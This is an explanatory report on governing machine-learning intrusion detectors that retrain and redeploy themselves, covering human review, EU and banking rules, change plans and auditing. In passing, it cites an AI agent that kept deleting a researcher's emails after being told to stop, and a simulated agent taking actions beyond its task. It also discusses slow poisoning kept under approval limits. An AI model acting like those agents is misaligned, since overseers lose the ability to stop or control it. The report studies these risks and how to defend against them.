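Security vendors argue that attacks have become too fast for people. In *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, Bianco writes that human analysts can't keep up when an attack takes minutes instead of weeks. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, and Cisco sells security products. Rik Ferguson, a vice president at the security vendor Forescout, calls for defenders to "assume autonomy", according to EM360Tech.

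Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* makes this case most carefully. It accepts autonomous defence only if the system understands what it is protecting, acts within tight limits, can reverse its actions and can explain them. People would set the limits and step in when something unusual happens. The article calls an analyst who approves automated decisions without context an "operational liability", which is close to Green's view. The claim about speed also comes from sources other than vendors. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out attacks at machine speed.

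### Whether a fast attack needs a fast model update

Attacks that take minutes don't necessarily require the detector to change in minutes. In Help Net Security's *Why SOCs are moving toward autonomous security operations in 2026*, which argues for autonomy, the fast responses are disconnecting a laptop with ransomware and ending a compromised user's sessions. People approved these steps beforehand, and the detector already in service can trigger them without a new model.

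Retraining during an attack that the current detector misses probably won't help, since the pipeline may learn that the attack is normal. The pipeline also learns slowly. AIDR checks for drift once a day and trains on 21 days of data, so an hour-long attack would make up 0.2% of the training set. Waiting an hour for approval therefore makes little difference to such a system.

The speed argument for skipping review is stronger over days. Attackers who use AI to vary their methods could make a detector stale sooner, and a delay in replacing it would then let more attacks through. Suppose the current detector has started to miss 50 of the 100 daily attacks and its replacement would catch nearly all of them. A four-hour review would let about eight more attacks through. If the current detector still works, the same delay would let through almost none. Stopping a replacement that would halve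 recall for six days, as long as Microsoft's Gmail fault lasted, would prevent about 290 missed attacks.

The case for skipping review is therefore strongest when the deployed model has clearly failed. An analyst who recognises the new method can then also write a narrow rule for it while the review continues.

### Reviewing some of the updates

An organisation can keep people involved without asking them to approve everything. The table assumes 3,000 updates a week and ten minutes per review.

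| Arrangement | Review time per week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | 500 hours | Tired reviewers let bad updates through |
| Review only large changes (here, 5% of updates) | 25 hours | Small changes can add up |
| Review a random 5% | 25 hours | Any one bad update has a 95% chance of escaping review |
| Veto period | Up to 500 hours | Silence counts as approval |
| Power to halt the pipeline | None until something looks wrong | Someone has to notice the fault |

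To review only large changes, a team needs a way to measure them, such as the share of events on which the two models disagree. In the experiments of *Pay Only for Disagreement*, 98% of harmless updates passed this kind of check without any labels. If all 3,000 updates were harmless, reviewers would have 60 left to check, which would take ten hours. On the example network, however, a challenger could miss every attack that the incumbent catches and still disagree with it on only 99 of the day's 10 million events. The limit on disagreement should therefore apply separately to alerts and to stored attacks. Comparing the challenger with a much older model, as for slow poisoning, would help reveal small changes that add up.

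Random sampling works best against faults that affect many models at once. If a broken data feed spoils 60 of the 3,000 updates, a 5% sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If reviewers recognise only 39% of the bad models they see, the chance of finding the fault falls to about 70%, which is still good for 25 hours' work.

The effect of a veto period, like AIDR's, depends on what happens when nobody answers. At night or over a holiday, it gives the same result as having no reviewer. As with an inconclusive test at the promotion gate, the right default depends on whether the incumbent model still works.

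Rules that people set in advance can also leave too many decisions for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated AI agent that took seven actions beyond its task. Participants who approved every action individually let through about 40% of these, while those who first wrote rules let through about 60%. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they usually said yes. Security engineers might do better, but a rule that refers every doubtful update to a person still depends on that person to reject the bad ones.

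The ability to halt a pipeline has no drawback until someone uses it, but it has to work from outside the system. Yan mentions an AI agent that kept deleting a safety researcher's emails after she told it to stop. A reliable switch for a pipeline that deploys its own models would revoke the software's permission to deploy.

In this example, a random sample, a review of large changes and a halt switch would together take about 50 hours a week. If the reviews are good, this looks like a better use of people's time than 500 hours of routine sign-off. An organisation can measure how good they are by planting known errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. The paper also suggests moving people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval. Adding ten deliberately damaged models to each week's reviews would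 take under two hours. After four weeks, 40 such models would be enough to tell a reviewing team that catches 40% of bad updates from one that catches 80%. The pipeline must refuse to deploy the damaged models even if a reviewer approves them.

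## Which rules apply to a model that changes after approval

Approval usually covers one version of a system, which someone tests and signs off, and lasts until the next version. A self-governing pipeline produces its own new versions, which creates three governance gaps. Where a rule ties approval to a fixed version, the approval either lapses when the pipeline replaces that version or carries over to a model that nobody has examined. An organisation may also treat a model file as data and skip the change-control checks it applies to software, as Cloudflare did with its feature file. Finally, when deployment is triggered by a preset rule, the decision to deploy may have no named owner.

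### One detector, replaced at 3 a.m.

Suppose the example network belongs to a bank with offices in Frankfurt, New York, Toronto and London. On Monday evening the bank moves its file storage, and the detector's false positive rate triples. A drift alarm starts a retraining run. The AutoML search selects an isolation forest, which passes the deployment gate at 3 a.m. and replaces the neural network in service. The detector can suspend user accounts as well as raise alerts.

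By the time the security team arrives at 9 a.m., the new model has scored about 2.5 million events, including about 25 attacks, and no one has looked at the model. Whether the bank has broken a rule depends partly on the country and partly on what the bank uses the detector for.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers the detector

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, reserves its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and protecting a bank's network isn't one of them. The nearest entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

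Even in those sectors, most intrusion detectors would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* does not count components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" as safety components. Its examples of safety components include systems that monitor water pressure. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but can't override its articles, so the articles' definition of a safety component still matters.

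*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed that definition. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, the Commission's draft guidelines focus on whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A detector that looks for stolen passwords at a water company would therefore remain outside the definition, but it would probably be covered if it also shut down pumps when their readings looked dangerous.

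On this reading, the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply to the bank's detector, so those rules don't stop the bank from replacing it without human review. The main doubt about this reading concerns the bank's own staff.

### When intrusion detection becomes employee monitoring

Annex III also covers AI systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work. A detector that keeps a profile of each user, like NIDES, follows what employees do all day and scores how unusual it is. It certainly monitors their behaviour, but it is harder to say whether it evaluates them in the sense of the Act.

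The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may eventually settle this. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* describes the examples in this category as tools that allocate work, set pay, assess performance, monitor behaviour or affect dismissal. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* calls the Commission's reading broad and notes that it extends to freelancers and platform workers. On that reading, a bank couldn't avoid the category by profiling only its contractors.

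The deciding factor is the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in its instructions and marketing. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. A detector that looks for intruders who use stolen accounts is not meant to judge the employees those accounts belong to, so the better reading is that it falls outside. A product that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data, and sends the ranking to their managers, probably falls inside.

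The same software can also become high-risk when its purpose changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, describes a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants and reconfigures it to assess existing staff for promotion as well. The bank would similarly change its detector's purpose if its personnel department began to use anomaly scores in appraisals. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that makes a system high-risk in this way takes on the provider's duties.

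The Act has an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the exemption isn't available to systems that profile people, and mentions monitoring tools based on behavioural scoring. A per-user anomaly score comes close to that description, so the exemption would be little help here.

### What a high-risk detector could change without a new assessment

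Even if the detector counted as high-risk, the Act would not require a person to approve each new model. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. This detector can suspend accounts at 3 a.m., so the bank would probably need someone on call then who could stop it.

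Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoning of the training data. A pipeline that trained on unread alerts as if they were normal traffic would be hard to defend under either requirement, because those alerts are so easy to leave out.

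The most important rule for unattended retraining is that a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The assessment checks that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements before it goes into service. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

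Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider had "pre-determined" them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Omnibus rewrote another paragraph of Article 43 but didn't change this one.

If the bank's documentation described nightly retraining, both types of algorithm, the gate's tests and the expected performance, the swap would need no new assessment. If it mentioned only the neural network, the isolation forest would be an unplanned change. That change would be substantial only if it affected compliance, for example by making the detector less accurate than documented. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of software architecture as an example of something that may affect compliance, and a new type of algorithm seems closer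 to that than new weights are.

It is also uncertain whether the detector "continues to learn". The recital describes this as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", but neither model in the example learns in service. The pipeline trains a replacement elsewhere and swaps it in. It seems sensible to treat the pipeline and the detector as one system, since the effect on the network is the same either way. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

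A larger weakness is that, for every Annex III category except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It therefore both writes and approves the plan that lists the permitted changes. CERRE calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice for providers. A provider might permit any change that doesn't reduce balanced accuracy by more than 0.1 points, which would allow false alerts on the example network to triple if recall stayed the same. An authority could object later, but nobody outside the company would see the wording beforehand.

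A change that stays within the plan can still cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a model to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and the model's provider recalibrates it under a change plan written in advance. A separate system on the ward uses those estimates to set its alarm thresholds. After the recalibration, the ward system receives inputs it was never tested on, although nobody has changed it.

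The bank could have the same problem if a separate tool suspended every account with a score above 90. Suppose the neural network gave such scores to 100 events a day and the isolation forest gives them to 1,000. The tool would act on ten times as many events, but each system's own assessment would still look valid. A useful change plan would set limits for both the model's accuracy and the number of events scoring above 90.

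A change can also be risky even if the model stays the same. CERRE describes an HR department that lowers a hiring tool's cut-off score through the vendor's ordinary settings page, and asks whether this could count as a substantial modification. Lowering a detector's alert threshold is the same kind of change, and change control that covers model files but not thresholds would miss it.

### When these duties start

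None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt unless it later undergoes "significant changes" in its design. The Omnibus doesn't define "significant". A bank that started a high-risk detector in November 2027 could argue that nightly retraining changes the model but not the design, and so keep the exemption for years. The argument is fairly strong if only the weights change, but weaker if the pipeline switches to another type of algorithm. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

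If the bank bought its detector, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more than the AI Act. It sets security requirements for software on the EU market and lists intrusion detection systems among the important products that need stricter assessment. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Like the AI Act, it requires a product to be reassessed after a substantial modification, but a security update that reduces risk and doesn't change the intended purpose generally doesn't count as one. The law wouldn't cover a detector that the bank built for its own use, because the bank never puts it on the market.

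### What bank supervisors expect

The rules for banks are much more likely to cover the 3 a.m. replacement. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with banks' computer systems in general. Supervisors elsewhere rely on guidance about "model risk", the harm a bank can suffer from using a model that is wrong or misused. The main documents are the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), and *Guideline E-23* (2025) from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI).

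| Rules | In effect from | Who they are for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | 17 January 2025 | Most financial firms in the EU | Law |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 (UK) | 17 May 2024 | Banks that have approval to calculate capital requirements with their own models | Supervisory expectations |
| Federal Reserve, revised guidance (US) | 17 April 2026 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Guidance that isn't enforceable by itself |
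| OSFI, E-23 (Canada) | 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory expectations |

DORA comes closest to closing the whole gap. Article 9 requires a bank to ensure that all changes to its computer systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified" in a controlled manner. It covers software and "security parameters", so a bank would struggle to argue that a new detection model is only data. The bank's management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk, so the model has an accountable owner, though one far removed from its daily operation.

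The approval requirement is hard to meet when a pipeline deploys a new model at 3 a.m. without human review. DORA's detailed rules require the function that approves a change to be independent of the one that requests or implements it. If the same engineers wrote the training code and the promotion gate, the gate isn't meaningfully independent of them. A separate risk team could own the gate's tests and limits, and approve them as a standing rule for routine retraining. DORA doesn't specify whether a standing approval is enough. That seems a reasonable reading, because DORA bases change management on risk, but the bank should agree it with its supervisor before relying on it.

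DORA's rules also let a bank make emergency changes first and assess and approve them afterward. The bank might justify doing this once after the file storage move, when it had 20,000 extra false alerts a day. A pipeline that did it every night would be using an emergency exception as its normal procedure.

The US guidance is less demanding. It replaced SR 11-7, which had been the standard for American banks since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists three other documents that the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

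Under the new guidance, a model is a "complex quantitative method" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The isolation forest probably qualifies. But the guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences and lets a bank treat a model as immaterial, so the bank might decide that a security tool needs little more than monitoring. The definition also excludes fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A simple point gate, which compares two scores to decide which model runs, might therefore fall outside it, and a bank could validate its detectors without ever examining the rule that deploys them.

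According to the guidance, "validation generally occurs prior to a model's first use", with an exception for urgent needs. Whether a retrained model counts as a new model is unclear. The guidance allows the timing of validation to depend on how often a model changes, so a bank could validate the pipeline and then monitor its results. That monitoring would include comparing the model's output with real outcomes. On the example network, this comparison is possible for false alerts but not for missed attacks, because nobody has counted them.

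The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A promotion gate can reject a challenger model that fails its test, but the bank would still need people to question the test itself. They wouldn't have to review every model or be available whenever one is deployed.

The Federal Reserve says that ignoring the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. According to KPMG (2026), criticism would arise only if poor risk management were linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers conventional AI models but not generative or agentic ones. If an AI agent rewrote the detector's code each night, the guidance would cover only the detector, at least until the agencies act on their planned request for information about generative and agentic systems.

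Canada's guideline deals with self-changing models most directly, but it doesn't take effect until May 2027. Austin and Ariganello (2026), in *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*, note that it will replace a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions. Under the new version, institutions should have processes for "autonomous re-parametrization", which is close to what the bank's pipeline does. Its risk ratings account for a model's autonomy and possible security impact, so a bank would find it hard to exclude an intrusion detector from the guideline's scope.

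E-23 also lists changes to algorithms or parameters among the events that should lead to a model review. The reviewer has to be independent of the developers. Nightly retraining changes the parameters each time, so a literal reading would require 365 reviews a year for one detector. At four hours each, they would take 1,460 hours, most of one person's working year. OSFI probably doesn't intend this, since the guideline ties the extent and frequency of reviews to a model's risk rating. A bank could use only an automatic check for retraining that stays within set limits, and send larger changes, such as the switch to an isolation forest, to a reviewer.

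Under the guideline, the bank's model inventory should name each model's approver, defined as a unit, an individual or a committee. Software doesn't fit that definition, so the entry for the 3 a.m. model would have to name the people who approved the pipeline's rules. That would at least make them aware that they are responsible for its choices. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline doesn't prohibit any modelling approach, so the bank can keep its pipeline if it can show who controls it.

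Unlike the others, the UK expectations cover the combined effect of recalibrations. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* merged the expectation for models that recalibrate dynamically with the one for model changes in general. According to KPMG's (2023) summary, banks should assess these recalibrations together over a long enough period to see whether they need to intervene.

This is a real improvement on checking each update separately. Suppose the bank's gate accepts any challenger that raises false alerts by no more than 1% compared with the incumbent. Each update looks harmless, but if every one used the full allowance, the false positive rate would double after

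ln 2 / ln 1.01 ≈ 70 nights.

After a year it would be about 38 times as high (1.01³⁶⁵). Neither the gate nor a person checking one update at a time would detect a problem. The UK regulator also wants each bank to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework, including the procedure that allowed the 3 a.m. model to be deployed without that manager's approval.

### Security standards and the definition of a change

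Outside finance, many organisations take their change control rules from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). US federal agencies must use it, and companies can choose to. Its control on configuration changes, CM-3, requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them after considering their effect on security, and record the decisions.

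However, CM-3 first requires the organisation to decide which types of change it will control. An organisation that lists software, hardware and settings but omits model files can fully comply with the standard while its detector changes every night. Adding models, feature lists and thresholds to the controlled items fixes this and takes almost no effort.

Once they are on the list, the requirements can be strict. CM-3 applies to systems with a moderate or high security impact. For high-impact systems, NIST also requires an automated mechanism that blocks each change until the designated approvals arrive. The 3 a.m. replacement would breach this unless the organisation counted a standing approval as one of those designated approvals. IT departments already work this way with "standard changes", which are routine, low-risk changes that someone has authorised in advance, such as password resets.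 Replacing the detector for a whole bank is much more consequential, so the standing approval would need far tighter conditions.

NIST hasn't yet filled this gap with binding requirements for AI. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework includes change management and a way to override the system among the things to plan for after deployment, but the framework is voluntary and sets no limit on how much a model may change. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular uses, including one for predictive AI that an organisation trains or adjusts itself. That overlay would be the natural place to specify that a model file counts as a controlled part of the system.

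### Approving the changes in advance

The rules are more developed for medical devices in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying for permission each time. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later.

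The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the new model must achieve. It assesses the risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and commit to releasing the update only if the software finds at least as many tumours as before. Any change outside the plan falls under the normal rules, which may require a new application.

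The AI Act's exception for changes fixed in advance is based on the same idea. But the FDA reviews the plan before the device reaches patients, whereas most providers of high-risk systems under Annex III would assess their own plans. This makes the FDA's version more credible but slower.

The approach is attractive for a self-governing pipeline because it moves approval from the model to the procedure and requires someone to write down beforehand what the pipeline may do. The plan would settle in advance whether the 3 a.m. replacement is allowed, since it would specify whether the pipeline may use isolation forests.

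But attackers study a bank's detector and adapt to it, whereas tumours that look different in a new group of patients haven't changed in response to the medical device. An attacker who knew that the bank allowed 1% more false alerts each night could poison the data slowly enough to stay within that limit. Keeping the limits secret would help for a while, but the plan should still assume that an attacker, perhaps a former employee, will learn them.

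Medical test results are also easier to verify. A biopsy can usually confirm whether a scan showed a tumour, but the bank can't measure recall on live traffic, so its plan can set recall conditions only for stored and staged attacks.

No regulator currently approves plans for changing intrusion detectors. The bank's own independent risk team could do so, with the supervisor free to inspect the plan. If a new kind of attack required a change that the plan left out, the team could approve it within hours, whereas waiting months for a regulator would be too slow.

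A plan for the bank's detector might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Limit | Why an adversary makes it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Weights and alert threshold of two named algorithms; new data sources need a person | An attacker may control a new source |
| False alerts | No more than 12,000 a day, whatever the incumbent's figure | Small increases could otherwise add up |
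| Stored attacks | For each attack type, no more misses than the last model that a person reviewed | Slow poisoning may have affected yesterday's model |
| Account suspensions | No more than 100 a day without a person's consent | A poisoned model could lock out the staff |
| Expiry | After 90 days, promotions stop until a person renews the plan | Attack methods change faster than the plan |

Under this plan, the 3 a.m. replacement would go ahead if the new isolation forest passed the tests and produced, say, 10,500 false alerts a day. If it produced 15,000, the plan would block it, even though the incumbent is producing 30,000 after the file storage move. The plan therefore needs a rule for an incumbent that has already failed. It could deploy the better model for 24 hours and wake the person on call, who would decide whether to keep it.

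Fixed limits also go out of date through ordinary business changes. If the bank bought a competitor and its traffic doubled, even a good detector would exceed the limit of 12,000 false alerts, and the pipeline would stop promoting models until someone raised it. The bank could make such interruptions rare by setting generous limits, but attackers could exploit those looser limits too.

With these changes, advance approval suits an intrusion detector better than requiring a signature for every model or requiring no approval. It addresses the fixed-version problem by approving a range of versions, and whoever renews the plan every 90 days is the named owner of the promotions made under it. The medical version lacks the expiry date and the comparison with an older model, so it would mostly protect the bank against its own mistakes and much less against a patient attacker.

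## How an auditor can check a system that keeps changing

If an auditor examines the bank's new isolation forest on Tuesday and reports on Friday, the pipeline may already have replaced it through three nightly retrainings. The findings might still hold for later models, but testing one version can't establish that.

Audit results can go out of date even without nightly retraining. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in details such as name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. By September 2026, providers had retired two of the four models tested a year earlier and withdrawn a third from the access route the study used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit of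 a hiring tool for up to a year.

Facchini recommends auditing the system again whenever the model changes and recording which version produced each response. The bank could easily add a version number to every alert. Auditing every change would require up to 365 audits a year, but a comprehensive audit can take several months (Ajarra and Basu, 2026, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*).

Ajarra and Basu propose that the auditor work out in advance which future models would keep the audited property, so the owner can switch between them freely. They prove that an auditor can identify all of these models if the set of possible updates is finite, but not if the set is so flexible that it can fit any pattern in any amount of data. Their main example is fairness, though the approach extends to prediction error. It assumes that the data distribution stays the same, so drift would undermine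 the result.

For a self-governing pipeline, it is more practical to audit the rules and the history of decisions as well as the current model.

| What the auditor examines | Question | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model | How well does today's detector work? | How tomorrow's will work |
| The pipeline's rules | Which models could the rules let through? | Whether the software follows the rules |
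| The history of decisions | Did the software follow the rules, and how did the promoted models perform? | How the pipeline handles situations that haven't occurred |

### What to record about each update

To examine past decisions, the auditor needs a lineage record, which describes the data, code, settings, tests and decision behind each model. The textbook chapter *ML Operations* points out that machine-learning teams often have no standard way to track these things, which makes past results hard to reproduce.

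A useful record identifies each file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes even slightly. The table shows an invented record for the bank's 3 a.m. update, under a change plan like the one in the previous section.

| Field | Entry for Tuesday 12 May |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Drift alarm at 22:10 on Monday: D = 0.19 for bytes per connection, limit 0.09 |
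| Data snapshot | No. 412: 2 million events since the file storage move, 2 million from the previous 20 days; hash 9f3a… |
| Labels | 1,140 from analysts; unread alerts left out |
| Code and settings | Training code version 5be2…; software library versions; isolation forest with 200 trees; alert threshold 0.71 |
| Search | 40 candidates, with the score of each |
| Random seed | 20817 |
| Model file | Hash c07d… |
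| Gate result | Pass at 03:00: 10,500 false alerts a day (limit 12,000); missed 11 of 1,000 stored attacks (last reviewed model: 12), with no increase for any attack type |
| Rule version | Change plan 7, approved by the head of model risk on 2 March, expires on 31 May |
| Rollout | Shadow running from 01:40; all machines at 03:01 |
| Rollback | None by 09:00; previous model kept, hash 41d0… |
| Actions | Six accounts suspended by 09:00, with the event behind each |

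An auditor could see from this that the bank followed its plan and that the plan has a named owner. But the new model went from shadow running to every machine within a minute, with no canary release, so the auditor should ask why the plan allows that.

The pipeline should keep the same record for challengers that fail the gate as for those that pass. Suppose the gate has a 5% chance of passing a challenger that is no better than the incumbent. After 20 independent attempts with such challengers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the pipeline recorded only the successful attempt, an auditor would see a convincing pass and not know about the other 19.

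Storing the snapshots is affordable. At one kilobyte per event, a snapshot of 4 million events takes up 4 gigabytes, and a year of nightly snapshots takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the snapshots record what employees do all day and the bank may have to delete the data. The hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct deleted data from the hash.

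### Why an exact rerun may fail

With the snapshot, code, settings and seed, the auditor can train the model again. An isolation forest retrained this way on the same software versions should normally be identical to the original. If it isn't, the record is probably incomplete.

A neural network may differ slightly each time it is trained, because graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and the order can vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Over millions of training steps, such differences can lead to different weights. An AutoML search with a time limit is even less repeatable, since a busy server tries fewer candidates and may pick a different algorithm.

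The auditor therefore needs a tolerance, and can set one by rerunning the training 19 times with different seeds and taking the range of false alert counts. If the original model's count falls outside that range, that is a reason to investigate. Even if the same process produced all 20 models, this would happen 10% of the time, because the original has a 2 in 20 chance of having the highest or lowest count. With 39 reruns, the chance drops to 5%.

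The auditor should compare the two models' alerts and the specific stored attacks that each model misses. The share of events on which the models agree is a poor basis for a tolerance, because even very different detectors agree on nearly all events.

The gate's decision needs no tolerance, since comparing recorded scores with recorded limits should give the same answer every time. But a perfect rerun doesn't test the quality of the data, so if an attacker poisoned the snapshot, the rerun will reproduce the poisoned model.

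### Tests of the pipeline itself

The easiest test is to replay past decisions. The auditor takes a year of records, applies the rule version in force on each date to the stored scores, and compares the results with what the pipeline did. If the pipeline promoted a model with 12,400 false alerts when the limit was 12,000, the software is faulty, someone overrode it, or someone altered the record. The auditor can also compare the gate's forecasts of false alerts with the number analysts received the next day.

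Replaying the year under a stricter rule is less reliable. The replay is exact only until the stricter rule first rejects a model that the real pipeline accepted. After that, a different model would have been in service, which would have changed the analysts' labels and the later training data.

An auditor can stage harmless attacks, as the security team does on its canary machines. A tester might log in from an unusual country or copy a folder of dummy files at night. If the detector flags all 30 of 30 independent attacks of this kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall on such attacks is above 90% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%). The testers should vary the accounts and machines they use, or later models may learn to recognise the test.

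An auditor can also use simulated attacks to check whether the pipeline adds missed attacks to its training data as examples of normal behaviour. The auditor keeps a private list of the simulated attacks and looks for them in the next data snapshot. This test should run in a separate copy of the pipeline so that the live detector doesn't learn to ignore such attacks.

The auditor can use the same copy to test faulty and poisoned data. The copy must have its own data store and no access to production. The table lists some faults and the response the auditor should expect to each.

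| Fault | Expected response |
|---|---|
| A feature file that lists every feature twice | The loading test fails and the incumbent stays |
| One office's events missing for an hour | Training stops until a person investigates |
| Ninety known attacks labelled as normal | The gate rejects the model because it misses more stored attacks |
| A challenger that never raises an alert | The gate rejects it |
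| One account's behaviour shifts slightly every night for two months | The limit on data from one source or a comparison with an old model raises an alarm |

The last test is the hardest to pass and the slowest, though the copy can process two months of stored data in much less than two months.

A rollback rehearsal should measure how long it takes to get the older model running on every machine. It should also include the next scheduled retraining, because restoring yesterday's model achieves little if the pipeline reinstalls the faulty one at 3 a.m. The bank should occasionally restore a model from three months ago, since changes to data formats can make old models impossible to load. About four attacks arrive per hour, so an hour-long rehearsal on the live network carries some risk, but the older model would probably still catch most attacks.

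The auditor should choose a random sample of the year's promotions for people to examine, and add every promotion that changed the algorithm or came close to a limit. If reviewers find no faults in 59 randomly chosen promotions, probably fewer than 5% of the year's promotions are faulty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5%). This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 39%, as in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the auditor needs a random sample of about 150.

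### Losing half a point a week

Small losses of recall can add up in the same way as the small increases in false alerts in the previous section. Suppose the bank retrains weekly and the gate lets a challenger's recall on stored attacks fall by up to half a percentage point, or five attacks in 1,000. This is a reasonable allowance for noise. But if every model used all of it, recall would fall over the year by

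52 × 0.5 = 26 points,

from 99% to 73%. On the example network, that would raise the number of missed attacks from one a day to 27. None of the 52 comparisons with the previous week's model would reveal it.

Comparing every challenger with the same old model solves this. If the gate also requires each challenger's recall to stay within two points of the January model's, it blocks the fifth such update.

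Medical researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated automatic rules for approving updates to diagnostic software. A new model had to be better in either sensitivity (recall) or specificity (the share of healthy people it classifies correctly) and could be up to five points worse in the other. In one simulation, each proposed model lost 2.5 points in one measure and gained 1.25 in the other, and the two measures swapped each time. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the final model's sensitivity.

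| Models that the new one must match | Steadily worse proposals | Proposals that improve and worsen |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| None (never update) | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each new model only with the last approved one allowed the slow decline. Comparing it only with the original prevented the decline but worked badly in the second simulation, where the original was poor and a later model could lose most of the improvement made since and still pass. Requiring each new model to match every approved model worked well in both simulations. A bank could get most of this benefit by comparing challengers with the incumbent, January's model and the best model that a person has reviewed since.

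These simulations assumed a stable population. When Feng and colleagues made the models' ranking change over time, the strictest rule averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to software. An intrusion detector would need a full analysis more often, perhaps whenever the bank renews its 90-day plan.

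Drift also makes the comparison with a fixed model harder to interpret, because a change in the data isn't the same as a decline in the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) emphasises this distinction. Suppose an auditor tests three models in December and finds these recalls.

| Model | On January's stored attacks | On December's stored attacks |
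|---|---|---|
| January's model | 99% | 70% |
| The current model, after 52 updates | 73% | 73% |
| A new model that engineers trained from scratch on checked data | 97% | 95% |

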